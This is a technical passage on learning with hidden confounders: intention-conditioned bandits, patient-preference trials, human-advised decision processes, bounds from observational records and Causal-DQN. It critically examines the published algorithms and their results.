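The remaining differences are small in comparison. A wrong choice in the first casino loses 0.30 wins on average, so a regret of 11.03 corresponds to about 37 wrong choices and a regret of 0.94 to about three. A regret of 0.94 is hardly distinguishable from zero, because luck alone makes the total vary by about 15 wins between repetitions, which leaves a standard error of 0.5 even after averaging over 1,000 repetitions. The simulations also do not show how much of the gain over the contextual version comes from the records and how much from the weighting.

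### Adding the results of a trial

Causal Thompson Sampling starts from records of free play but does not use the inspectors' trial, which Forney and colleagues add. Their algorithm averages three estimates for each cell, giving more weight to those that appear more precise. One is the average reward from the learner's own plays in that cell.

The *cross-intent* estimate applies the algebra for Paradoxical Switching to a larger table. To estimate machine x's win rate for intention x', the learner takes x's trial average and subtracts the part due to people with other intentions, using its current estimates for them. Call the remainder R(x, x'). If all the inputs are exact, it equals P(x') × E[Y_x | X' = x'], so dividing by P(x') gives the cell. For someone about to play machine 1 who considers machine 0,

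R = 0.40 − ¼ × (0.20 + 0.50 + 0.60) = 0.075,

and 0.075 / ¼ = 0.30, as in the table. This estimate contains real information, because the trial results reduce the number of undetermined cells from twelve to eight.

The *cross-arm* estimate is meant to use experience with another machine, z, under the same intention:

E[Y_x | X' = x'] = R(x, x') × E[Y_z | X' = x'] / R(z, x').

Forney and colleagues describe this as information that z provides about x. However, R(z, x') is P(x') × E[Y_z | X' = x'], so the fraction on the right is 1 / P(x'). With machine 2 as z in the same example, R(z, x') is 0.40 − ¼ × (0.50 + 0.20 + 0.30) = 0.15. Dividing this by machine 2's win rate for this intention, 0.60, gives the ¼ that the learner already knew. The formula is therefore the cross-intent estimate with a noisier value for P(x'), and once P(x') is known, wins on machine 2 contain no information about machine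 0. The formula also cannot make up for not knowing how common each intention is, because the learner needs the shares of all the other intentions to calculate R, and those shares already determine P(x').

The averaging also gives these calculations too much weight. It treats the cross-intent and cross-arm estimates as separate evidence, although any error in R(x, x') affects both. It also uses the average variance of the other cells in the column as the variance of the cross-intent estimate. When intentions are equally common, the errors in those cells add up, so with four machines the true variance is three times as large, even if the trial average is exact.

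The method nevertheless performed well. Over 3,000 plays in the four-machine casino, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, its regret was 42.23, compared with 65.04 for the 2015 approach, which used intentions and records but no trial. In a four-machine version of Paradoxical Switching, the figures were 36.91 and 64.70. These savings are useful but small compared with the 600 wins, or 0.20 per play, that a player would lose by ignoring intentions in the four-machine casino. The gain probably comes from the trial data and the cross-intent estimate. Forney and colleagues compared four algorithms, but none uses the cross-intent estimate alone, so their results don't show whether the cross-arm estimate helps or hurts.

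### A guarantee on regret

Neither of these papers proves how quickly its algorithm learns. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee do so for *Ctf-UCB* ("Ctf" stands for "counterfactual"), their algorithm with a separate copy of UCB1 for each intention. Suppose intention x' has come up n(x') times, and the learner responded with x on n(x, x') of those occasions. The algorithm plays the action with the highest value of

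average reward so far + √(2 log n(x') / n(x, x')).

The second term is a bonus for actions that the learner has seldom tried with this intention, and it shrinks as the evidence accumulates. After T plays with K actions, the regret compared with the best intention-conditioned policy is at most

C K √(T log T),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the casino. The proof adds up the regrets of the copies. One copy that plays n times has a regret of at most C√(K n log T). The sum over K copies is largest when all the intentions are equally common, so that n = T/K, and it then equals the bound. Since √(T log T) grows more slowly than T, the average regret per play approaches zero.

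The corresponding bound for ordinary UCB1 is smaller by a factor of √K because UCB1 has fewer averages to learn, but it applies only to regret relative to the best single action. An algorithm that ignores intentions can lose at a constant rate forever relative to the best intention-conditioned policy. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee state that this loss is at least 0.5 per play in some environment, and refer to the two-machine casino for the construction. The gap in that casino is only 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, which is too small to show this.

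The statement is still correct, and a simpler casino proves it. On each play, only one of two machines pays, chosen by a fair coin, and the lights always attract the gambler to the other one. A gambler who always switches wins every time, while one who ignores the inclination wins half the time. No casino with two machines can have a larger gap, because the trial averages of the two machines always add up to at least the reward of the best intention-conditioned policy. The better machine therefore earns at least half of that reward.

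### Trials that ask people what they would choose

A programmer can read a simulated gambler's intentions directly, but real people have to reveal theirs. For this, medical researchers use the *patient-preference trial*, which takes into account which treatment participants would prefer. Political scientists have adapted it to study the news. *Persuading the Enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019) used it to find out whether partisan news changes people's opinions or mainly attracts people who already agree with it.

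They surveyed 7,298 people in the United States online. Early in the survey, participants said whether they would choose an article from the conservative Fox News, the liberal MSNBC or the Food Network. After some unrelated questions and distraction tasks, the researchers randomly split them into two groups. One group chose which article to read, and the other read one picked at random. The Fox article opposed legalising marijuana and the MSNBC article supported it, but the two were otherwise nearly identical. Participants then answered ten questions on drug policy, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most permissive) to 1 (most restrictive).

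Among people who chose for themselves, Fox readers scored 0.16 higher than MSNBC readers. In the group that was assigned an article, the researchers could compare people with the same stated preference. Reading Fox instead of MSNBC raised the score by about 0.04 among people who preferred the Food Network and 0.035 among those who preferred Fox. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant among those who preferred MSNBC. If people who choose Fox would score 0.035 lower after reading MSNBC, the article accounts for about a fifth of the 0.16 gap, and the rest comes from differences between the people who choose each source.

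This study measures an opinion instead of a reward, but otherwise the random group provides a three-by-three table of intended and executed actions. The formula K(K − 2) also explains why the researchers had to ask about preferences. They note that a free-choice group and a forced group would have been enough with two options, but that a third option makes the stated preference necessary.

The study also checks the consistency property, which few experiments can do. People whom the researchers happened to assign their preferred source had average opinions that matched those of people who had freely chosen it. This supports filling the matching cells from ordinary behaviour, at least for a short news article.

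### Catching the intention at the right moment

People do not always choose what they say they prefer. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues used the free-choice group to compare stated preferences with actual choices and to calculate how much the mismatch could matter. They first assumed nothing about the opinions of people whose answer differed from their choice, which gives the widest possible range for each effect. They then limited how far the opinions of people who state a preference could differ from those of people who act on it, and looked for the largest difference at which the direction of the effect was still certain. This shows how inaccurate the answers would have to be to overturn a conclusion, though it doesn't correct the inaccuracy.

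Researchers can also observe behaviour instead of asking. Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, in *Media Measurement Matters*, combine a survey experiment with records of the websites participants visited, and compare people's stated preferences with those their browsing suggests. Browsing records avoid inaccurate answers, but they show people's habits rather than what they intend on a particular occasion. Habits may be adequate for studying news, where tastes are fairly stable, but they would be useless in the casino, because a gambler's usual machine doesn't reveal whether they are drunk on a given night.

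Even an honest person may change their mind several times before acting. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe a gambler who intends to play one machine, has doubts, switches to another and perhaps switches again. They count only the final choice as the intention. This is the right definition for combining the experiment with old records, because those records show what people did after they finished deliberating. If the experimenter interrupts too early, some of the people recorded as intending M1 would have ended up playing M2, so the free-play average for M1 is no longer the right value for their cell.

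However, a learner that relies only on its own randomised plays doesn't need the final choice. It can use whatever it recorded, because the action that follows is still chosen at random. An early impulse may even be more informative. Some gamblers might first feel drawn to a machine in the usual way, then remember a resolution always to play M1. Their final choice is the same every night, so only the impulse they suppressed reveals anything about the drink or the lights. If recording both is easy, a learner could do so and find out from the rewards which is more useful.

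The interruption may change the intention. A gambler who has to name a machine might reconsider, or might feel committed to a hasty answer. To test for this, an experimenter can ask a random half of the gamblers which machine they are about to play, let everyone play freely, and compare the choices and win rates of the two halves. If the halves differ, averages from people who weren't asked don't belong in the table for people who were. The learner's own averages remain valid as long as it asks everyone the same way when it later uses the policy.

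How long to wait between the question and the action depends on whether it is worse for the answer to influence the action or for circumstances to change before it. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues put other tasks in between so that stating a preference would be less likely to influence the later choice. In the casino, the lights might change or the gambler might sober up during a delay, and the stated intention would then reflect circumstances that no longer exist. The car in the example from Skalnes avoids both problems because its computer detects the driver's choice without asking and responds at once.

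## Keeping a human adviser in a sequence of decisions

A gambler's choice of machine affects only the current play, but a doctor's choice of treatment also affects the patient's condition at the next visit. The standard model for such problems is a *Markov decision process*. At each step, the learner observes a *state* s, such as a test result, and takes an action x. It then receives a reward and observes the next state. Apart from chance, both depend only on the current state and action, so knowing the earlier history would not help the learner predict them. This is called the *Markov property*. The learner tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t and the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1.

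An action can be worth taking for its immediate reward or because it leads to a better state. The *Bellman equation* combines the two. Let Q(s, x) be the total reward the learner can expect if it does x in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Then

Q(s, x) = R(s, x) + γ Σ P(s₂ | s, x) × max over x₂ of Q(s₂, x₂), summed over every next state s₂,

where R(s, x) is the average immediate reward. A computer can solve this by starting with a guess for Q and recalculating the right-hand side until the values stop changing.

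### Adding the intention to the state

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, give the learner a human adviser who perceives things that it cannot. At each step the adviser forms an intention x', and the learner treats the pair (s, x') as the state. The Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, x', x) = R(s, x', x) + γ Σ P(s₂, x₂' | s, x', x) × max over x₂ of Q(s₂, x₂', x₂), where the sum is over every s₂ and x₂'.

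Here R(s, x', x) is the intention-conditioned reward among cases in state s, E[Y_x | S = s, X' = x']. The probability in the sum covers both the next state and the action the adviser will intend there. A learner that doesn't know these quantities can estimate them by interrupting the adviser and randomising the action at every step. As with a single decision, using the intention cannot lower the best achievable reward. The intention adds nothing if the adviser decides using only what the learner also observes.

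A learner that uses the human's intended actions has more average rewards to estimate than an ordinary learner. With two states and two actions, it has eight instead of four. Bareinboim and colleagues give an algorithm that learns from repeated episodes in this setting, and state that its average regret per episode approaches zero. They also state that in some environments, any algorithm that ignores intentions will lose at least 0.08 per step, however long it runs.

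### Hidden causes that last

The new equation is valid only if the pair (s, x') has the Markov property. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that it does when the hidden causes at each step are independent of those at other steps. A hidden cause may still affect the intention and reward at its own step, as well as the next state.

Many hidden causes persist from one decision to the next. Suppose that half of a doctor's patients are frail, but the records don't show which ones. At each visit the doctor makes a fresh judgment, and intends to operate on 80% of the robust patients and 20% of the frail ones. If the doctor intends to operate today, the patient is robust with probability 0.80. That probability rises to 0.94 if the doctor also intended to operate at the last visit, and falls to 0.50 if not. Today's intention is no longer a sufficient summary, because earlier intentions are further evidence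 about the same hidden cause.

This makes the problem a *partially observed Markov decision process*. The learner has to keep a belief b(u), the probability of each hidden state u given everything so far, and update it at each step:

new b(u₂) ∝ P(x₂' | s₂, u₂) × Σ P(s₂, u₂ | s, u, x) × b(u), summed over every u.

The sum predicts how the hidden state has changed since the last action, and the first factor adjusts that prediction for the adviser's new intention. The sign ∝ means the learner rescales the results to add up to 1. Planning becomes much harder because the learner needs a good action for every possible belief, not just for each state in a short list.

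Zhang and Bareinboim also show that adding intentions can destroy a Markov property that the problem had without them. This can happen even with fresh hidden causes, if some of them also affect the observed state. Suppose that a patient's recent diet affects both a test result and the doctor's inclination, while the patient's mood affects the inclination and the outcome. A learner that ignores the doctor needs only the latest test result. A learner that considers the doctor's caution also needs earlier results, which help it infer whether the caution is due to diet or mood. If the earlier results already explain today's result, the caution is more likely to be due to mood.

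### A simulated physician

Zhang and Bareinboim's main example is a physician who treats a patient over many visits. The state is the patient's level of corticosteroid (a hormone), which is low or high, and the action is to give a drug or withhold it. The reward is 1 if the patient is healthy at that visit and 0 otherwise. The patient's mood and wealth also affect the outcome. The physician knows both, but for privacy reasons the hospital's software has no data on either.

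The physician follows a rule like the one that steered the casino's gamblers. When the hormone level is low, the physician gives the drug if the patient is either poor or in a negative mood, but not both. When the level is high, the physician does the reverse. Zhang and Bareinboim set the rewards so that this is always the worse treatment. Averaging their table over mood and wealth gives these chances of being healthy:

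| Hormone level | Treatment the physician intends | Opposite treatment | Either treatment, given to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The two treatments look equally good at either hormone level unless the physician's intention is known. Going against that intention raises the chance of health by 0.60, so following it could only be better if it brought a larger benefit at later visits. Under the published probabilities, a low hormone level at the next visit is worth at most about 0.13 more in future reward than a high one, and the choice of treatment changes the chance of a low level by no more than 0.5. The future benefit is therefore below 0.07, and the best policy is always to do the opposite of what the physician intends.

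The simulation used a discount factor of 0.99 and gave these cumulative rewards:

| Who decides | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|
| Physician | 4,649 |
| Random choice | 12,147 |
| Autonomous agent | 12,162 |
| Agent that reads the physician's intention | 19,650 |

With this discount factor, a single patient's total cannot exceed 100, so the figures must pool many patients or visits, and only their ratios mean much. The agent that reads intentions earned 62% more reward than the autonomous one, although its adviser did far worse than random choice. The autonomous agent had a complete model of the rewards and transitions, so more data would not have helped it. It could have done about 3% better than random choice by steering patients towards the healthier hormone level, but in the simulation it seems to have missed most of that gain.

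In a second experiment, the agents had to learn the model while making decisions. The agent that used the physician's intended actions reached an average reward of about 79, compared with 50 for the autonomous agent and 19 for the physician. It took 25 episodes to reach that level, or two if it started with 5,000 records of the physician's past decisions, which already show what happens when the physician's choice is carried out.

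These simulations use known rewards and provide no evidence about real physicians. Zhang and Bareinboim chose the physician's rule and the payoffs to make the point as clearly as possible. They also redraw the patient's wealth at every visit, which keeps the problem Markov but is unrealistic. If wealth persisted, the agent would in general need the belief updates described above.

### Consulting the physician only part of the time

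An agent that reads every intention needs a physician at every visit, which removes much of the reason for automating the job. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore study a *hybrid* agent that may consult the physician at no more than a fraction δ of visits. At each visit, the agent first decides from the hormone level alone whether to consult the physician, and it can use the physician's intention to choose the treatment only if it does. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that may ask its driver for input during at most 10% of the driving time.

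Without the budget, an agent can find the best policy by *linear programming*, a standard way of maximising a sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each combination of state and intention. The budget adds another linear constraint, but the agent also must not use an intention it hasn't asked for. This condition involves ratios of the unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear or convex, and Zhang and Bareinboim use polynomial optimisation methods instead.

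| Limit on consultations | Cumulative reward | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 12,162 | 0% |
| 10% | 13,023 | 11% |
| 50% | 15,580 | 46% |
| 90% | 18,736 | 88% |
| No limit | 19,650 | 100% |

The gain is almost proportional to the number of consultations, so the hybrid has little advantage over an agent that asks at random. This is because knowing the intention raises the chance of health by 0.30 at both hormone levels, from 0.55 to 0.85 at a low level and from 0.45 to 0.75 at a high one, so there is no especially good time to ask. A budget would be much more useful if the physician's knowledge mattered in only some states. If it mattered only at high levels, and these made up half of the visits, a 50% budget would achieve the whole gain.

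### Following the clinician first and switching later

Even if a hospital is willing to pay for constant advice, clinicians may not give reliable answers when their decisions keep being overruled. Laurendeau and colleagues propose an *initiation regime* to avoid this. At first, the clinician makes the decisions and the algorithm records them. Once the algorithm selects a different treatment from the one the clinician intends, it takes over permanently, without using the clinician's intentions for later decisions. The time of the switch can differ between patients. Until the switch, clinicians have good reason to state their real intention, because it determines the treatment.

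This order makes sense if the clinician's advantage shrinks over time. Early in treatment, a clinician may notice frailty or subtle symptoms that nobody records, while later the test results and the patient's response to treatment are in the database. The best initiation regime does at least as well as either clinicians alone or the best conventional algorithm alone, because a regime can leave every decision to the clinician or give every decision to the algorithm. A policy that used the clinician's truthful intention at every step could do even better.

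Learning such a regime requires an unusual trial. Old records and an ordinary trial are enough for one decision between two treatments, but not for two decisions in a row. The records cover patients who chose both treatments with their doctors, and the trial covers patients who were assigned both at random. Neither includes patients who chose the first treatment with their doctors and were then assigned the second at random. Laurendeau and colleagues suggest randomising the point at which each patient leaves ordinary care and enters the trial. With two decisions, this takes seven arms instead of four.

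They tried the method on synthetic data modelled on a trial of treatments for chronic back pain. The real trial had 630 patients and did not record what their physicians would have recommended. The simulation therefore generated 630 trial patients and 1,000 patients in ordinary care, and tested the resulting policies on 20,000 new ones. Higher scores are better:

| Version of the simulation | Physicians | Best conventional algorithm | Initiation regime |
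|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.80 | 9.88 | 10.10 |
| Stronger role for the hidden cause | 8.64 | 10.55 | 11.23 |

The confidence intervals for the initiation regime and the conventional algorithm do not overlap in either version. However, some of these averages exceed 10, the maximum on the pain scale the outcome represents, so the differences do not predict how much pain relief patients would get. Laurendeau and colleagues obtained the second row by changing how the hidden cause interacts with the treatments, which shows how much the benefit depends on that assumption.

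Hospitals already use a similar mixture of human and computer decisions. Laurendeau and colleagues cite a 1998 trial that randomly assigned patients on anticoagulants to dosing by physicians or by a computer. For 79% of the patients in the computer group, physicians set the doses for the first three weeks, until the program had enough history for them to trust it. The computer group's clotting measurements were closer to target. This supports the mixture over ordinary care, but the trial did not randomise patients between the mixture and a computer that set every dose, so it doesn't show that having physicians set the early doses helped.

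### Intensive care: follow, override or reverse

Stensrud and colleagues apply the single-decision version to whether a deteriorating patient should go to intensive care. Just before the decision, the hospital asks the doctor, "If you were to choose, would you transfer this patient?" For each type of patient, defined by recorded facts such as age and clinical measurements, the algorithm gives one of three instructions: do what the doctor intends, do the opposite, or give every patient of that type the same treatment whatever the doctor intends.

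With two options, the hospital needs only three survival rates to choose the instruction: the rate when doctors decide, the rate if everyone of this type is admitted, and the rate if nobody is. Suppose 85% survive when doctors decide, 80% if all are admitted and 82% if none are. The doctors must be matching patients to treatments well, so the hospital should follow them. If only 75% survived when doctors decided, they would be matching patients badly, and the hospital should do the opposite of what they choose. If the doctors' rate lay between the other two, the hospital should give everyone whichever option has the higher survival rate.

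This is because the two policies in each comparison differ for only one group of patients. Replacing current practice with "admit nobody" changes nothing for patients the doctor would not have admitted. If survival falls, the fall must come from patients the doctor would have admitted, so admission is better for them. Stensrud and colleagues propose measuring all three rates in a trial with one arm for each policy. The trial doesn't have to record doctors' intentions in the arms that impose a treatment, although using the result may require asking for them later.

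*Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* learns intensive-care admission policies from existing data on patients referred for assessment in 48 British hospitals in 2010 and 2011. The analysis relies on an *instrumental variable*, something that affects who gets treated but has no other connection with survival. It uses 60% of the data to learn policies that aim to maximise seven-day survival and the other 40% to evaluate them. Unlike the physician simulation, it uses decisions made by real doctors. But the survival rates under the new policies are still estimates that depend on causal assumptions, since no hospital followed the policies.

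Stensrud and colleagues also describe a way to use the results without making doctors reveal their intentions. The software can show two recommendations in advance, one for doctors inclined to admit the patient and one for doctors who aren't. Doctors can then check the one that applies to them and reconsider if it differs from what they intended. The guarantee no longer holds if they don't follow the recommendation. Testing this arrangement would require recording what doctors intend both before and after they see the recommendations.

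### Do experts know something the algorithm doesn't?

All these methods need the expert's choice to carry information that the learner lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this and applies it to emergency-room decisions about 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors had to decide whom to admit to hospital, and could use a standard risk score calculated from nine facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital in that time.

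By this standard the doctors were right 55% of the time, because they admitted 86% of patients to avoid missing dangerous cases. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%. A hospital might conclude from these figures alone that the doctors add nothing.

The test compares pairs of patients who are identical on all nine facts. If doctors know nothing else useful, which patient they admit from each pair should be a matter of luck. Swapping the two decisions should then reduce errors as often as it increases them. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have increased errors and only two would have reduced them. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

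The evidence that the doctors know something is strong, but the effect is small. In the other 956 pairs, swapping the two decisions would have made no difference. Using a coin flip to decide whether to swap each pair's decisions would add about 40 errors among the 2,000 patients, so the doctors' extra knowledge improved accuracy by about two percentage points. The comparison also accounts for only nine facts, and a hospital could record more. For example, a doctor might ask about blood-thinning medication, which the score leaves out but a better database could include.

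The outcome measure may also be flawed. Only a patient in hospital can have an urgent procedure there, so admitting a patient may itself make it more likely that the patient is recorded as having needed admission. Alur and colleagues partly address this by noting that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, and that their measure counts discharged patients who come back.

Even a perfect version of this test would not show that knowing the doctor's intention helps to choose an action, because the same treatment may be best whatever the doctor intends. The three-arm intensive-care trial is more relevant because it compares patients' outcomes under different decisions.

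*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) presents a later method for finding where human judgement improves predictions. The method sorts cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than a constant guess. It then tests whether the expert's predictions are related to the outcome within each group. Suppose that half of the patients in a group have a collapsed lung, and that a radiologist diagnoses 70% of patients correctly, both among those with the condition and among those without it. Predicting a probability of 0.5 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Predicting 0.7 when the radiologist diagnoses a collapsed lung and 0.3 otherwise lowers the error to 0.21. If the radiologist's opinion is unrelated to the outcome, the method gives it no weight.

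In a test on chest X-rays, experts did not beat the algorithms on average, but their judgement improved the predictions for nearly 30% of patients. The experts may have had access to a hidden cause, or they may have interpreted the same image in a way that the models could not, in which case a stronger model might need them less. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) develops the same approach, using human input only where it improves on every feasible algorithm. Since the method identifies the patients whose predictions an expert could improve before anyone consults one, a hospital could spend a limited consultation budget on them, which the simulated hybrid could not do.

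## Learning from records that show rewards but not intentions separately

Records of free choices show how well people do when they follow their inclination, but not how they would do if they went against it. Intention-specific randomisation would fill this gap, but a hospital that has only old patient files cannot randomise treatments that doctors have already given. It can still work out a range for how well each treatment would do, and it may have other data that narrow this range.

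### Worst-case bounds

The average reward from imposing x covers people who would have chosen x anyway and people who wouldn't:

E[Y | do(x)] = P(x) × E[Y | X = x] + (1 − P(x)) × E[Y_x | X' ≠ x].

The records supply everything on the right except the last factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does that factor. Setting it first to 0 and then to 1 gives

P(x) × E[Y | X = x] ≤ E[Y | do(x)] ≤ P(x) × E[Y | X = x] + 1 − P(x).

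In the first casino, half of the gamblers choose each machine and 15% of them win, so the bounds for each machine are 0.075 and 0.575. The true value of 0.30 is within these bounds, but they are the same for both machines, so they don't help anyone choose between the machines.

The range has width 1 − P(x), so it is narrow for common actions and wide for rare ones. More records of the same kind make the estimates of its two ends more precise but don't bring the ends closer together. Bareinboim and colleagues credit the bounds to Charles Manski and James Robins, who published them around 1990, and cite a proof that the bounds can't be tightened without another kind of data or further assumptions.

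An example from Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Transfer Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits*, shows that identical records can be consistent with very different trial results. People choose action 1 in 90% of cases, and they win 90% of the time whichever action they choose. The action may make no difference, in which case a trial would find a 90% win rate for both. Or people may win 90% of the time on the action they prefer and 10% of the time on the other, in which case a trial would find win rates of 82% for action 1 and 18% for action 0.

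These bounds can never prove that one action is better than another on average. The upper bound for x is at least the share of people who chose something else, and the lower bound for any other action is at most the share who chose it, so the ranges always overlap or touch. The records also can't show that anyone should go against a particular inclination, because the alternative might pay nothing. The only exception is when those who followed the inclination never earned anything. A learner that saw the gamblers' intentions and chose the action with the best worst-case payoff would follow all of them, and would win 15% of the time instead of 45%.

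*Risk-Averse Multi-Armed Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) notes that the bounds are usually loose, and tightens them by assuming that the learner knows how common each hidden state is. Suppose that 30% of gamblers choose a machine and half of them win, so the plain bounds are 0.15 and 0.85. Suppose also that the only hidden cause is whether a gambler is drunk or sober, and that half are drunk. Even if all the machine's players were drunk, they would be only 60% of the drunk gamblers, and the other 40% would win just as often on it. Half of the drunk gamblers, or a quarter of all gamblers, would then win, so the lower bound rises to 0.25. The same argument for losses reduces the upper bound to 0.75. If there were a second hidden cause, the true value could be outside this range.

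### Speeding up a later experiment

Before it starts experimenting, a learner might treat old records as its own plays. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated this with two machines that win 66% and 36% of the time when players are assigned to them. Their published bounds imply that people in the records won about 11% of the time on the better machine and 30% on the worse one. A learner that treated 5,000 such records as its own plays had a regret of 1,499.70 out of a possible 1,500 over its next 5,000 plays, so it played the worse machine almost every time.

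Zhang and Bareinboim's method uses the records only to calculate bounds on each machine's win rate. Like UCB1, it plays the machine with the highest plausible win rate, but it caps that rate at the machine's upper bound. The worse machine's upper bound was 0.51, so once the better machine's plausible win rate stayed above that, the algorithm stopped playing the worse one. Its regret was 0.47, or fewer than two wrong plays, compared with 17.97, or 60 wrong plays, for the same algorithm without the records.

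A correct upper bound is never below a machine's true average, so it cannot make the best machine look worse than it is. It helps only if a worse machine's upper bound is below the best machine's true average. This can happen only when people chose the worse machine often and did badly with it. In the Paradoxical Switching casino, the upper bounds are 70% and 57.5%, while the better machine wins only 37.5% of the time, so the records neither help nor harm.

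In the clinic where the records favour the worse treatment, the upper bound on that treatment's cure rate is 50%. This is also too high to rule the treatment out, because the better one cures 40%. If the worse treatment cured 10% of the population instead of 30%, its upper bound would be 30%. When Bareinboim and colleagues simulated this version, their learner settled on the better treatment almost immediately.

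The records and the experiment must describe the same population, because the learner follows the bound when it disagrees with the learner's own results. If new visitors to the casino could win more often on a machine than its upper bound allows, the learner might abandon the best machine and never find out. Park and Lee study how to calculate bounds from related environments while allowing for mechanisms that may differ.

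### Preparing for the worst in a sequence of decisions

When decisions follow one another, an action the demonstrator didn't take might have earned a low reward and also led to a bad state. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, include both in a lower bound on the total future reward. Let a be the smallest possible reward and V(s) the largest value of Q(s, x) over the actions x. Their version of the Bellman equation is

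Q(s, x) = P(x | s) × [R(s, x) + γ Σ P(s₂ | s, x) × V(s₂)] + (1 − P(x | s)) × [a + γ × the smallest V of any state],

where the sum is over every next state s₂. R(s, x) and P(s₂ | s, x) are averages taken directly from the records, so the first bracket describes what followed when the demonstrator chose x. The second covers the times when the demonstrator chose something else. It assumes that x would have earned the smallest reward and led to the worst state. The learner then picks the policy that does best in this worst environment compatible with the records.

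*Causal-DQN* applies the equation to video games. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates Q from images of the screen. After each recorded step, an ordinary DQN adjusts its estimate only for the action taken. Causal-DQN also adjusts its estimates for all the other actions, moving them towards the worst case. It finds the worst state by sampling states at random and taking the one with the lowest estimated value.

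Li and colleagues tested it on 12 Atari games. The demonstrator was a pre-trained program that saw the whole screen. The learners saw a screen with some areas masked, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong or the right half of the ring in Boxing. These are average scores for five of the games after a million training steps:

| Game | Demonstrator | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrations | Causal-DQN |
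|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 288.8 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,316.8 | 1,191.6 | 881.8 | 1,747.6 |
| Average share of demonstrator's score, all 12 games | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

A DQN with a memory of earlier frames did no better, scoring 0.09. Causal-DQN outscored the demonstrator in seven games. The worst-case guarantee cannot explain this, because the lower bound never exceeds the demonstrator's expected return. Li and colleagues suggest that the demonstrator relied on irrelevant parts of the screen, which the mask removed.

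The impressive scores don't show that confounding caused the other learners to fail. In six of the games, including Breakout, the mask covers only the score and the remaining lives, which should have little effect on what an action achieves. The ordinary DQNs did badly there too, even the one that learned from its own play and had no confounded data. According to Li and colleagues, that learner usually starts to improve after three million steps.

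Causal-DQN may also succeed largely by imitation. Its equation can be rearranged as

Q(s, x) = worst case + P(x | s) × (observed return − worst case),

where the observed return is the first bracket. In many frames of a game, one move makes little difference to the return. The action with the highest value is then simply the one the demonstrator took most often, which is also what behavioural cloning would choose. Behavioural cloning was not among the methods in the comparison, so it is unclear how much the protection against confounding added.

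The guarantee also assumes that the hidden causes are independent from one step to the next, but in Pong a hidden paddle stays close to its position in the previous frame. The full algorithm replaces some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones, so the data were not purely passive records.

With a second, stronger demonstrator, Causal-DQN averaged 55% of the demonstrator's score. In Boxing it scored −16.9, because this demonstrator fights in the right half of the ring, which the learner couldn't see. When Li and colleagues masked the left half instead, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100. If the demonstrator never acts in the visible area, the records don't connect anything the learner can see with a good action.

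Causal-DQN also failed in Asterix, scoring 586 points against the demonstrator's 250,182. Li and colleagues think this is because the demonstrator varied its choice among several good actions, while a DQN always picks one. Another possible reason comes from the equation. When the demonstrator divides its choices among many actions, P(x | s) is small for each of them, so the worst case dominates every estimate.

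Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same worst-case reasoning to reaching goals and report success rates much higher than the standard method's.

If the learner can experiment later, an upper bound is more useful. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, calculate one by assuming the best case instead of the worst. They then give a simulated robot extra reward for moving to states with higher bounds. This extra reward doesn't change which policy is best, so a poor bound can slow learning but cannot make a bad policy optimal. Robots trained with it outperformed both robots trained without extra reward and robots whose extra reward came from methods that ignore confounding. However, to handle continuous movement, Juliani and colleagues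 replace the best state anywhere with a good nearby one, so their estimate may fall below the true value.

### Proxies for the hidden cause

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that reflects the hidden cause imperfectly. Two proxies can sometimes give an exact answer instead of a range, even if nobody knows how accurate they are.

Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are frail, which the doctors notice but don't record. Surgery saves 90% of robust patients and 40% of frail ones, so it would save 65% if everyone had it. Doctors operate mostly on robust patients, and 80% of those they operate on survive. The files also contain two blood tests from before the operation, and frail patients are more likely to have an abnormal result on each. Among patients who had surgery, the files show:

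| First test | Abnormal second test | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26% | 85% |
| Abnormal | 44% | 70% |

In the lower row, the second test is abnormal 18 percentage points more often and survival is 15 points lower, both because that row contains more frail patients. In the whole population, 50% have an abnormal second test, six points more than in the lower row. At the same ratio, survival falls by another five points, from 70% to the correct 65%.

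This calculation assumes that, among patients who had surgery, the first test is related to survival and to the second test only through frailty. If the condition that the first test detects were itself dangerous, the result would be wrong and the hospital could not tell from its files. The tests must also be informative enough. If the second test were abnormal in 34% of one group and 36% of the other, the hospital would have to extrapolate from a two-point difference, which would greatly magnify small sampling errors. Finally, a test with two results can distinguish only two kinds of patient, so the hospital would need more detailed proxies if there were three.

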